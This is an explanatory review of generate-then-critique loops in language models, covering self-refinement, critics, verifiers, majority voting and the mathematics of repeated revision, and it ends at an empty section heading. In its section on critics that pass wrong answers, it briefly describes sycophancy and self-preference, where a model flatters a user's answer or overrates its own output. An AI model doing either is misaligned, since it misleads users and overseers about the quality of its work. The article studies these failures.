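# Generate-then-critique loops in language models: when self-scoring and self-critique improve answers and when they reinforce the model's errors

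## How the loop works and how to tell whether it helps

A generate-then-critique loop runs a language model several times on one task. The model first produces one or more candidate answers. The same model or another one then scores the candidates and comments on them, and the loop either keeps the best candidate or sends one back for a rewrite. Developers use these loops to get better answers without retraining a model, and sometimes to produce training data for the next one.

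The generator writes candidate answers. The critic says what is wrong with a candidate and how to fix it, a scorer gives it a number or a rank, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. One model can play all these roles under different prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one to begin with. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already suggested that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. How far that holds depends on the task. A loop can help when the critic supplies information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but extra rounds don't help when the critic only repeats the generator's judgement.

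### One problem, two rounds

GSM8K is a standard set of grade-school math word problems. In one of them, Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The 0.75 already accounts for the absentees, so she needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags and spends $24.

Suppose the generator samples three candidates, meaning that it picks each word partly by chance, so one prompt can yield different answers. Candidate A, its critique and its rewrite follow a real run of GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model) that Huang and colleagues printed in full. Candidates B and C and all the scores are made up for illustration.

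| Candidate | Working | Answer | Score (of 10) | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 4 = 12 guests; 12 × 0.75 = 9 bags | $18 | 7 | Blames the figure of 0.75 per invited guest, then works out that three quarters of 16 is 12 |
| B | 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags | $24 | 6 | No error, but the explanation is thin |
| C | 16 bags, one per friend | $32 | 3 | Ignores the absentees |

The scorer has ranked a wrong answer, A, first. A loop that only chooses among answers would return A's $18. This one sends A and its critique back to the generator, whose rewrite gives 12 bags and $24. In round two, the scorer gives the rewrite a 9 and the critic finds no problems. The loop stops when the critic finds no problems or after four rounds, whichever comes first, so it returns $24.

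A wrong judgement is possible at every step. The scorer has already made one. The critique of A is also muddled, since the 0.75 comes from the question and the actual mistake was subtracting the absentees twice. The rewrite was still correct. A critic can also miss an error or report one that does not exist. In another printed run, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake, and the revision failed. The generator can also misapply good advice. The critic's mistakes affect when the loop stops, too. The loop ends too early if the critic passes a wrong answer, and repeated criticism of a right answer creates more chances for a revision to make it wrong.

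### Designs that are easy to confuse

Best-of-N draws N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It can pick a poor candidate, and it can only return an answer the model has already written. A rewriting loop can reach an answer that none of the samples contained, but it can also make a good answer worse.

The "generator" and "critic" in a diagram may be one model with two prompts or two separate models. Giving one model two prompts does not change its knowledge. REFINER, a system described in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), uses two models, training one to write reasoning steps and the other to criticise them.

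The critic's context also matters. In the gift-bag run, the review request came directly below the answer in the same conversation. A critic in a fresh context receives the candidate answer but not the conversation that produced it.

The most important distinction is where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without outside information. External feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as test results, a proof checker's verdict, retrieved documents or a human's comment. Some experiments include unacknowledged external feedback. If an answer key decides when the loop stops, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so the loop performs better than it could in practice. Huang and colleagues found that several early successes used an answer key in this way, and pointed out that someone who already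 has the correct answers has little need for the model.

### Where the method came from

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human-written critiques of summaries so that the models could write critiques for people to use. Human labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and they found planted flaws 45% of the time instead of 27%. The researchers also measured three abilities separately: answering, judging whether an answer has flaws, and describing the flaws. They saw no clear sign that the ability to describe flaws was catching up with the ability to judge whether they were present as models grew, which suggests that models could detect flaws they did not describe. They also suspected that using critiques to rewrite answers might not be better than other methods given the same amount of compute.

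Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the loop to generate training data. Their model at Anthropic answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and rewrote the answer, often repeating the critique and rewrite several times. They then trained a model on the final versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and they used its preferences as the training signal for harmlessness. Crowdworkers outside the loop judged success by comparing the resulting assistants.

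*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of the loop. It needs one model, no training and three prompts: one to write a draft, one to comment on it and one to rewrite it. The commenting prompt includes the question and the latest draft, while the rewriting prompt also includes every earlier draft and comment. The loop runs for at most four rounds and returns the last version. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

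Results varied widely around this average. Human and automatic raters' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements in code and mathematics and found that most failed because of the feedback, which misplaced the error in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

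An unclear first prompt also explains one of the gains. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% without any loop, and the refinement rounds lowered that to 75.1%. A fair test therefore needs a first prompt that states the whole task.

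In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a loop around signals from the environment. The model attempts a task, an evaluator grades the attempt, and the model writes itself a short lesson to read before trying again. In a text game about household chores, a simple rule flagged attempts that repeated themselves or ran past 30 actions, and the model completed 130 of 134 tasks. For trivia questions, an answer key graded each attempt. For programming, the model wrote and ran its own unit tests (small checks of what the code should return). This signal is only partly external, because the code is actually run but the model supplies the expected results.

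In an experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 improved only when it had both tests and its own written reflections. It solved 60% of the problems with neither and 68% with both. With reflections but no tests it fell to 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked and could not tell that they did. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%.

### Counting what a revision does

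After revision, an answer may have gone from wrong to right or from right to wrong, stayed right, or stayed wrong. The net change in accuracy is the first share minus the second, so it can be small even when many answers change. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reported all four shares for five recent models. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong, while 21.75% stayed right and 52.25% stayed wrong. Accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, although revision changed the result on 26% of the questions. On logic formulas, where an answer can be checked clause by clause, the same model corrected 17.9% and made no right answers wrong.

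A flat score can also mean that the model rarely changed its answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, changed its answers in 2.2–6.1% of cases, compared with 42–90% for ordinary models of similar size.

The key figure for a verifier is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a verifier accepts 76 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Yet only 10 of the 86 accepted answers are wrong, about 12%, because most answers were right to start with. Verifier gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Here that is 88% (76 out of 86) minus 80%, or about 8 points. A verifier that accepts wrong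 answers at the same rate as right ones has a gain of zero, even if most of the answers it accepts are right.

Shinn and colleagues report "false positive" rates for the tests their model wrote, meaning the share of passing programs that were wrong. The rate was 1.4% on one Python benchmark and 16.3% on another. On the second, the loop scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored alone.

### The comparison at equal cost

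A loop can beat a single answer simply because the model writes much more text. Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls to the model instead of one. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, *The Cost of Consensus* reports an average of 1,811 tokens (word pieces) for a single answer and 12,461 for self-correction.

The simplest alternative use of those tokens is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why it works. If each independent sample is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. Even at 30%, the right answer can win if the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting fails when the wrong answers agree. If two of Christina's three candidate answers had been $18, the vote would have chosen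 $18, and only a critic that interpreted the question better than the generator could have recovered the $24. A fair test measures how often a critic corrects the answer in such cases.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran that test on small Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) using two sets of math problems. Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question, used them to calculate voting accuracy at each number of samples, and compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons, the method was significantly worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

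Mirzaei sampled eight answers per question, then either asked the model to pick the best or used the most common one. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's pick was right 52.0% of the time, and the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. Differences in compute cannot explain this result. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, mostly because the larger model's pick agreed with the most common answer more often. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the larger model's pick was right at most a third of the time, though there were few such cases.

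In the same experiments, Mirzaei ran Reflexion without an answer key, so retries depended on the model's own assessment of its answer. The smallest model rated its first answer correct on all 300 questions and therefore never retried. It scored respectably because the loop amounted to a single answer, which takes little compute.

Older results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues got 88.2% on GSM8K from voting and 83.0% from a debate among copies of the model, using nine responses for each method. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven strategies with the same budget and concluded that the models of the time were mostly incapable of useful self-evaluation.

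The case for voting has limits. Mirzaei's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and voting doesn't work for summaries or essays, which have no majority answer to count. Voting can also discard correct answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, found that for small models a perfect rule for when to vote would reach 109–174% of the accuracy of voting every time, with less than a third of the computation. A verifier trained for the job can also beat voting, given enough computation. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), one needed 8 times the computation to match voting and was 3.8% ahead at 128 times.

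### Why a rising score proves nothing

When there is no answer key, someone outside the loop has to rate the answers, or a metric has to compare them with a reference. The loop's own score can't replace either check. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied loops that accept a rewrite only if the model scores it higher than the previous version. Under that rule, the accepted score can only go up, even if the answers get worse.

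Xu and colleagues give an example from translation, scored from 0 (perfect) down to −25. A sentence in Yoruba says that some four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translation called them "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Its two rewrites changed little beyond the opening words and a few adjectives. GPT-4 scored the three versions −11, −10 and 0, while a human rater scored them −11, −12 and −11. When Xu and colleagues instead supplied error reports from a program that could see a correct translation, the human scores went from −11 to −2 to −1. The reports gave only the place, type and severity of each error, so GPT-4 could do the rewriting but had lacked a reliable account of what was wrong.

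A model also overrates its answer more when it chooses among more candidates, because the highest of many unreliable scores is likely to be an overestimate. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points with a single sample and by 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. Further rounds of rewriting also increase the overrating.

### Three reasons a critic passes a wrong answer

A critic may approve Christina's $18 because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. If so, the same working would get a lower mark in another model's style. If a user has said that the $18 is their own work and that they are pleased with it, the cause may instead be sycophancy, the tendency to praise or agree with whoever the model is answering. In that case, removing the user's remark should change the verdict.

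The remaining possibility is that the critic, without any favouritism, misreads the question as the generator did, subtracts the absentees twice, gets $18 and agrees. Hiding who wrote the answer or starting a fresh context does not help, because the misreading comes from the model itself. Catching the mistake takes a critic that makes different errors, or external feedback. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported an early form of this problem, in which debating copies of a model settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a round of self-review on the newer Qwen3-8B kept the existing answer in 95% of cases on one test set. Average accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.1%. Voting over 64 samples reached 52.2% but took much more computation.

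Xu and colleagues measure bias as the model's score minus the true score, and all three causes can inflate this difference. Separating the causes requires experiments that hold the text fixed and change its stated author, or that hold the author fixed and change the model that judges.

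## What theory says a model can gain from judging itself

When one model both generates and critiques answers, the critic has no knowledge that the generator lacks. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so gains from self-training seem puzzling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can contain knowledge that rarely appears in its answers. On this view, a loop creates no new knowledge and only uses computation to bring out what the model learned in training.

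### Sharpening

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The probability of a given answer is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its words. Finding the most probable answer is much harder, and no known method does it efficiently in the worst case.

Suppose a model begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "B" it always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest word at each step, starts with "A" and produces one of the 20% answers. If the model instead samples five answers and keeps the most probable one, it finds the 40% answer 92% of the time.

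Huang, Block and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward the answers the model itself scores highest. The score can be the answer's probability, as in this example. It can also be the model's verdict when prompted to judge the answer, or the total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer, which majority voting estimates. A developer can sharpen at answer time with best-of-N, or train the model on its own highest-scoring answers so that it produces them in one attempt.

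The account holds only if the self-score tracks quality and the model already gives the top answer a reasonable probability, a condition called coverage. If that probability is 5%, 50 samples include the answer 92% of the time, but if it is 0.1%, they include it only 5% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to one over this probability, whatever sampling method the developer uses. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this bound, but only under further assumptions about the model's structure. Training the model on its own best-of-N choices also requires a model flexible enough to imitate them.

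These proofs concern how reliably a model reaches its most probable answer. That this answer is correct is a separate assumption. If misreading Christina's gift-bag problem makes $18 the model's most probable answer, sharpening makes the model give $18 more often.

In experiments with seven models on six reasoning and knowledge tasks, keeping the most probable of 50 samples beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in many pairings but not all. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Sometimes the model was weak at the task and its probabilities were a poor guide. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the problem was instead that short answers have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the working. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the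 samples it selected this way raised its accuracy by about 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on GSM8K.

For most questions at least one of the 50 samples was correct, so a better scorer could have improved the results considerably. However, Huang, Block and colleagues did not test prompted judgement, which critique loops use. Their results support such a loop only if the model's written verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, and this is not guaranteed by the idea that checking is easier than generating. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, notes that some false claims are easy to catch because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take the same expertise to detect as to avoid.

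### Where repeated revision leads

The outcome of a loop that rewrites answers depends on K, the chance that a right answer stays right after a revision, and C, the chance that a revision corrects a wrong one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced these measures as the "confidence level" and "critique score".

Take K = 0.95 and C = 0.10, and suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right. Of those 60, 57 stay right. Of the 40 wrong ones, the revision repairs 4, so 61 are right afterwards. In general:

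next accuracy = K × current accuracy + C × (1 − current accuracy) = C + (K − C) × current accuracy

Accuracy stops changing when the number of wrong answers corrected in a round equals the number of right answers spoiled. If L is the accuracy at that point, then C × (1 − L) = (1 − K) × L, so L = C / (1 − K + C). With C = 0.10 and K = 0.95, L is 0.10 / 0.15, or 66.7%. Each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and L by K − C, which is 0.85 in this case.

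| Revision rounds | Accuracy from a 60% start | Accuracy from an 80% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 61.0% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula for repeated rounds and tested that prediction by planting right and wrong first answers in chosen proportions. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, ended at about the same accuracy whether it started from 0% or 100%.

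The same revision behaviour can thus help a weak model and harm a strong one. According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a revision raises accuracy only if C, the share of wrong answers repaired, exceeds (1 − K), the share of right answers spoiled, multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 5% of its right answers would have to repair 95% of its wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, which implies a limit of about 88%, well below the 93.6% it scored before any revision.

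If an answer key decides when to stop, K = 1 and accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds for any C above zero. With C still at 0.10, a model that starts at 60% reaches 86% after ten rounds. The key also raises C, because the model no longer has to notice that an answer is wrong, only to find a better one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives a baseline for multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses among the other three fixes a third of its errors by chance, on average.

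Developers can shift K and C with the prompt, but raising one usually lowers the other. A prompt that makes the model correct more errors can therefore still lower the loop's accuracy limit. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a plain repetition of the question with a prompt to look for errors, Llama3-8B's average C on three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, while its K fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. With those averages, the limit given by the formula falls from about 76% to 60%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised K and lowered C, which gives a limit of about 79%, although the model would approach it more slowly.

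### Whether the two rates stay constant

The equation is true by definition for a single round, but it can predict later rounds from the first only if K and C stay the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues checked this over several rounds with Llama3-8B and found both rates nearly constant. Curves calculated from one round also matched five-round results for the other models and datasets they tried. Their loop made constant rates more likely because it repeated the question and passed on only the latest answer, so earlier attempts could not influence the next one.

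Even then, the average rates can change because questions differ. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and each round of revision has a 20% chance of repairing each of 50 of them and no chance of repairing the other 50. C is 10% in the first round. If repaired answers stay right, about 16 of the repairable answers are still wrong after five rounds, along with the other 50, and C has fallen to 4.9%. C falls because most of the easy errors have been repaired, not because the model has become a worse critic. A forecast based on the first round is therefore too optimistic.

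Several experiments fit this pattern. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* measured almost no information gain after the first revision, in runs of up to five passes, and *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports mostly flat accuracy after the first revision over five rounds. Constant rates can also produce a flat curve, because accuracy settles quickly when K and C are close together. But with the rates in the table above, the first round closes only 15% of the gap, so if a loop started with those rates and went flat after one revision, its rates must have changed.

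A draft's revision history can also help predict whether further revision will succeed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied loops in which a checker gave the model exact feedback on its drafts. Among drafts still unsolved after four revisions, those that had repeated earlier versions were less likely to be solved in the next four. This held after adjusting for how much was currently wrong with the draft and how much earlier revisions had improved it. Two equally flawed drafts can therefore have different chances of success, which a formula based only on current accuracy does not account for.

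Reitich tested whether measured rates carry over to new conditions. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. Rates from two sets of problems predicted accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. When the third set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

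The rates also depended heavily on what the model received. Llama 3.2's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, but Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's from 83.8% to 67.4%. In another experiment, Llama revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when working alone and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Reitich then chained two different operations and multiplied their rates to predict the result. The prediction was close on average but missed two of the six groups of problems by more than 10 points. K and C are best treated as measurements of one prompt, with one kind of input, on one set of questions. They explain a result well and predict a similar one tolerably, but the calculated limit becomes less reliable further from the rounds actually run.

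### What a verifier adds

A verifier only accepts or rejects answers, so it cannot make a right answer wrong, as a rewrite can. Its gain depends on its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. For example, if a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 28 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 65.9% correct (54 out of 82), a verifier gain of 5.9 points. If the false acceptance rate is 30% instead, the verifier accepts only 12 wrong answers, and the accepted answers are 81.8% correct (54 out of 66), a gain of 21.8 points.

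Write p for the generator's accuracy, T for the share of right answers accepted and F for the false acceptance rate. Then:

verifier gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p

The calculation is simpler in odds. The generator's odds of being right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies these odds by T / F, which is 1.29 for the first verifier and 3 for the second. Because the improvement depends on this ratio, a strict verifier can be valuable even if it rejects most right answers. One that accepts 30% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 10, making accepted answers about 94% correct. It requires more sampling, with about five candidates for each acceptance instead of one or two.

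In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) proposed verifier gain, the improvement a loop approaches if it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The loop discards every rejected answer, so it returns a random draw from the accepted ones. They compared the predicted gain with the results of real resampling for 144 pairings of generator and verifier, and the match was closer with ten attempts than with three. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers.

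The formula can overestimate accuracy when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the generator's 60% average comes from equal numbers of easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. With the better verifier, 96.4% of accepted answers to the easy questions are correct, compared with 56.3% for the hard ones. A loop that continues until every question has an accepted answer therefore averages 76.3%, below the formula's 81.8%. The formula gives the easy questions more weight because the verifier accepts more of their answers.

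### Why more samples cannot repair a verifier

Sampling more answers does not make up for a weak verifier, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they do not change the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. On the hard questions above, that chance is 43.7% whether the first acceptance comes on the second attempt or the two-hundredth.

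Stroebl and colleagues tested the consequences on two programming benchmarks, using each benchmark's original short tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the short tests but failed the hidden ones. This limits how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes, and they found many such cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on newer and harder benchmarks.

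Extra attempts can even do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. If a correct program earns 1 point and a faulty one that passes loses 2, accepting an answer is worthwhile when its odds of being right are better than 2 to 1. In the example, accepted answers to easy questions comfortably meet that standard, but those to hard questions have odds of only about 1.3 to 1. The questions still open after many attempts are mostly hard, so the loop should eventually stop. When Stroebl and colleagues included such penalties in a simulation with up to 200 attempts, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and zero for some weak models, even with no penalty for computation.

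Only false acceptances create the ceiling. A loop whose proof checker never accepts a wrong proof has no such ceiling, and if the checker sometimes rejects a correct one, the loop can sample again. Most loops don't have a checker that reliable. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how tests written by a model would compare.

Another way to use extra computation is to ask the verifier about the same answer several times. This helps if its mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out. If it misreads the question the same way every time, the later verdicts add no information. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore extends the ceiling to repeated calls with correlated errors, and estimates the correlation from a small pilot run.

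### Why the winning score is too high

A simple case shows how far best-of-N can overstate the quality of its winner. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a scoring error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 8 candidates then has an average score of about 2.0.

Suppose a model picks the highest-scoring of 8 candidate answers, where each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 8 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 1.42 × 1.41, or 2.0. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so the winner's quality averages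 about 1.0. The winner is therefore a full unit better than an average candidate, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. A perfect scorer would have found a candidate with a quality of about 1.42.

The result depends on independence, which fails when the generator and scorer share an error, such as the misreading of the gift-bag question. If every candidate contains the error, the scorer overrates all of them equally. Adding 3 points to each score raises the winner's from 2.0 to 5.0 but doesn't change which candidate wins or how good it is.

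The misreading does more harm when only some candidates contain it, because the scorer then prefers those candidates. Suppose the scorer mistakenly adds an average of 1.5 points for each unit of quality a candidate lacks, and enough random error remains to keep the overall spread of scores the same as before. A candidate's score then falls by half a point, on average, for each unit of quality it gains.

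| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality, independent errors | Winner's quality, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

The scores are identical in the two cases, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a loop was finding better answers or searching more thoroughly for answers the scorer overrates. Real scorers probably fall between these extremes, and the same scorer may do well on one question and badly on the next. Score inflation in actual loops, such as the overrated translations that Xu and colleagues measured, is compatible with either case until someone checks quality independently.

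How well the generator covers good answers also limits the benefit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which best-of-N's average reward may stop improving with more samples when coverage is poor. Rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates instead of always taking the top score, reduced this problem.

### Critics with the same blind spot

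Adding critics seems a natural remedy for a critic that misses things. Gutiérrez calculates how far it can go by dividing wrong answers into those that a family of critics has some chance of catching and those that none of them can catch. Let b be the blind share of the wrong answers, and s the chance that one critic catches any of the others. If m critics work independently and every error they flag gets repaired, then:

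remaining error = initial error × (b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)^m)

Suppose 40% of answers are wrong, a quarter of these are in the blind spot, and each critic catches 60% of the rest. One critic reduces the error rate to 22%, three reduce it to 11.9% and five to 10.3%. Adding more critics cannot bring it below 10%. With no blind spot, five critics would reduce it to 0.4%.

Adding critics also produces more false alarms. If each critic independently objects to 10% of right answers, at least one of five critics will object to 41% of them. Gutiérrez's formula assumes that revision never damages a right answer, but in a rewriting loop each objection can lead to such damage. Past the first few critics, the loop repairs hardly any more errors while K continues to fall. Requiring several critics to agree reduces false alarms, but it also makes the panel miss more errors and doesn't remove the blind spot.

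The calculation also overestimates how many errors outside the blind spot a second copy will catch after the first has missed them, because errors that are hard for one copy of a model to detect tend to be hard for other copies too. Written feedback does not avoid this problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that when a critique rests on the same misconception as the draft, the revision may only reword the error.

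Training on the loop's output can make a blind spot larger or smaller. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a system in which a stronger teacher handles the answers that a verifier rejects. The verifier doesn't catch blind errors, so they never reach the teacher, but what the system learns from correcting detectable errors may also reduce the blind ones. In a synthetic study, blind errors started at 33.4% of all answers, and corrective training lowered the error rate toward a floor of 24.9%. Self-training offset part of this benefit by reinforcing the blind errors, and the error rate after eight rounds was 29.6%.

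Gutiérrez argues that a loop can get below the floor only if something reduces the blind share: new evidence, tools, formal checks, human expertise or a critic with independent training data. A critic from another developer may qualify, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the model's, since two companies can train on much the same text. A blind spot may also not be permanent, because a model that overlooks an error under one prompt may notice it under another. The sharpening account assumes that models contain some knowledge of this kind. Researchers have to measure a particular model's blind share on answers already known to be wrong, because the theory doesn't give a value for it.

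## Tests of revision on problems with known answers

In 2023, researchers repeated some of the early successes of self-correction without letting the answer key decide when to stop.

### The first dispute

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (trivia questions that combine several facts, which the models answered from memory). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again given that review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

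| Model and test | First answer | Revision with the key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain became a loss when the answer key was removed. Even the largest gain with the key is little evidence of reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among the untried ones for two rounds would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached through revision.

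Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. It changed far more answers on CommonSenseQA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong options that look somewhat relevant to the question. Asking the model to find problems may be enough to make it switch from one plausible option to another.

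They also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4 Turbo and on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. None of them raised accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA. The mildest, which told the model to verify its answer and explain, lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by half a point on each test after two rounds and Llama 2's by about 20 points. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models answered only 200 questions per test (100 for HotpotQA), so half a point is one question. The experiments are good evidence that these models gained nothing from reviewing their own reasoning, but weaker evidence that review harmed the best of them.

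In a survey of the wider literature, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had been mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. The RARR system, for example, searched the web to check its answers but not to write them. Such a system may produce good final answers, but a fair test of revision would also let the model search before its first draft. The same requirement doesn't apply to feedback from running code, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

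A survey by Kamoi and colleagues confirmed that the best-known successes of unaided revision relied on answer keys or poor first prompts. Self-Refine's first prompts sometimes included examples that didn't match the task. In Constitutional AI, the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer, which is reasonable for producing training data but makes the first answer easy to improve. The survey concluded that no earlier work had reliably shown a prompted model improving its answers to general tasks through its own feedback.

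The survey made an exception for tasks whose answers can be split into parts. A model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, and each check is easier than writing the list. The survey also noted broad agreement that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable, so the bottleneck is the critique. However, most of the negative studies had used simple critique prompts, so Kamoi and colleagues asked researchers to try strong prompts before reporting a failure.

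### Newer models and easier checks

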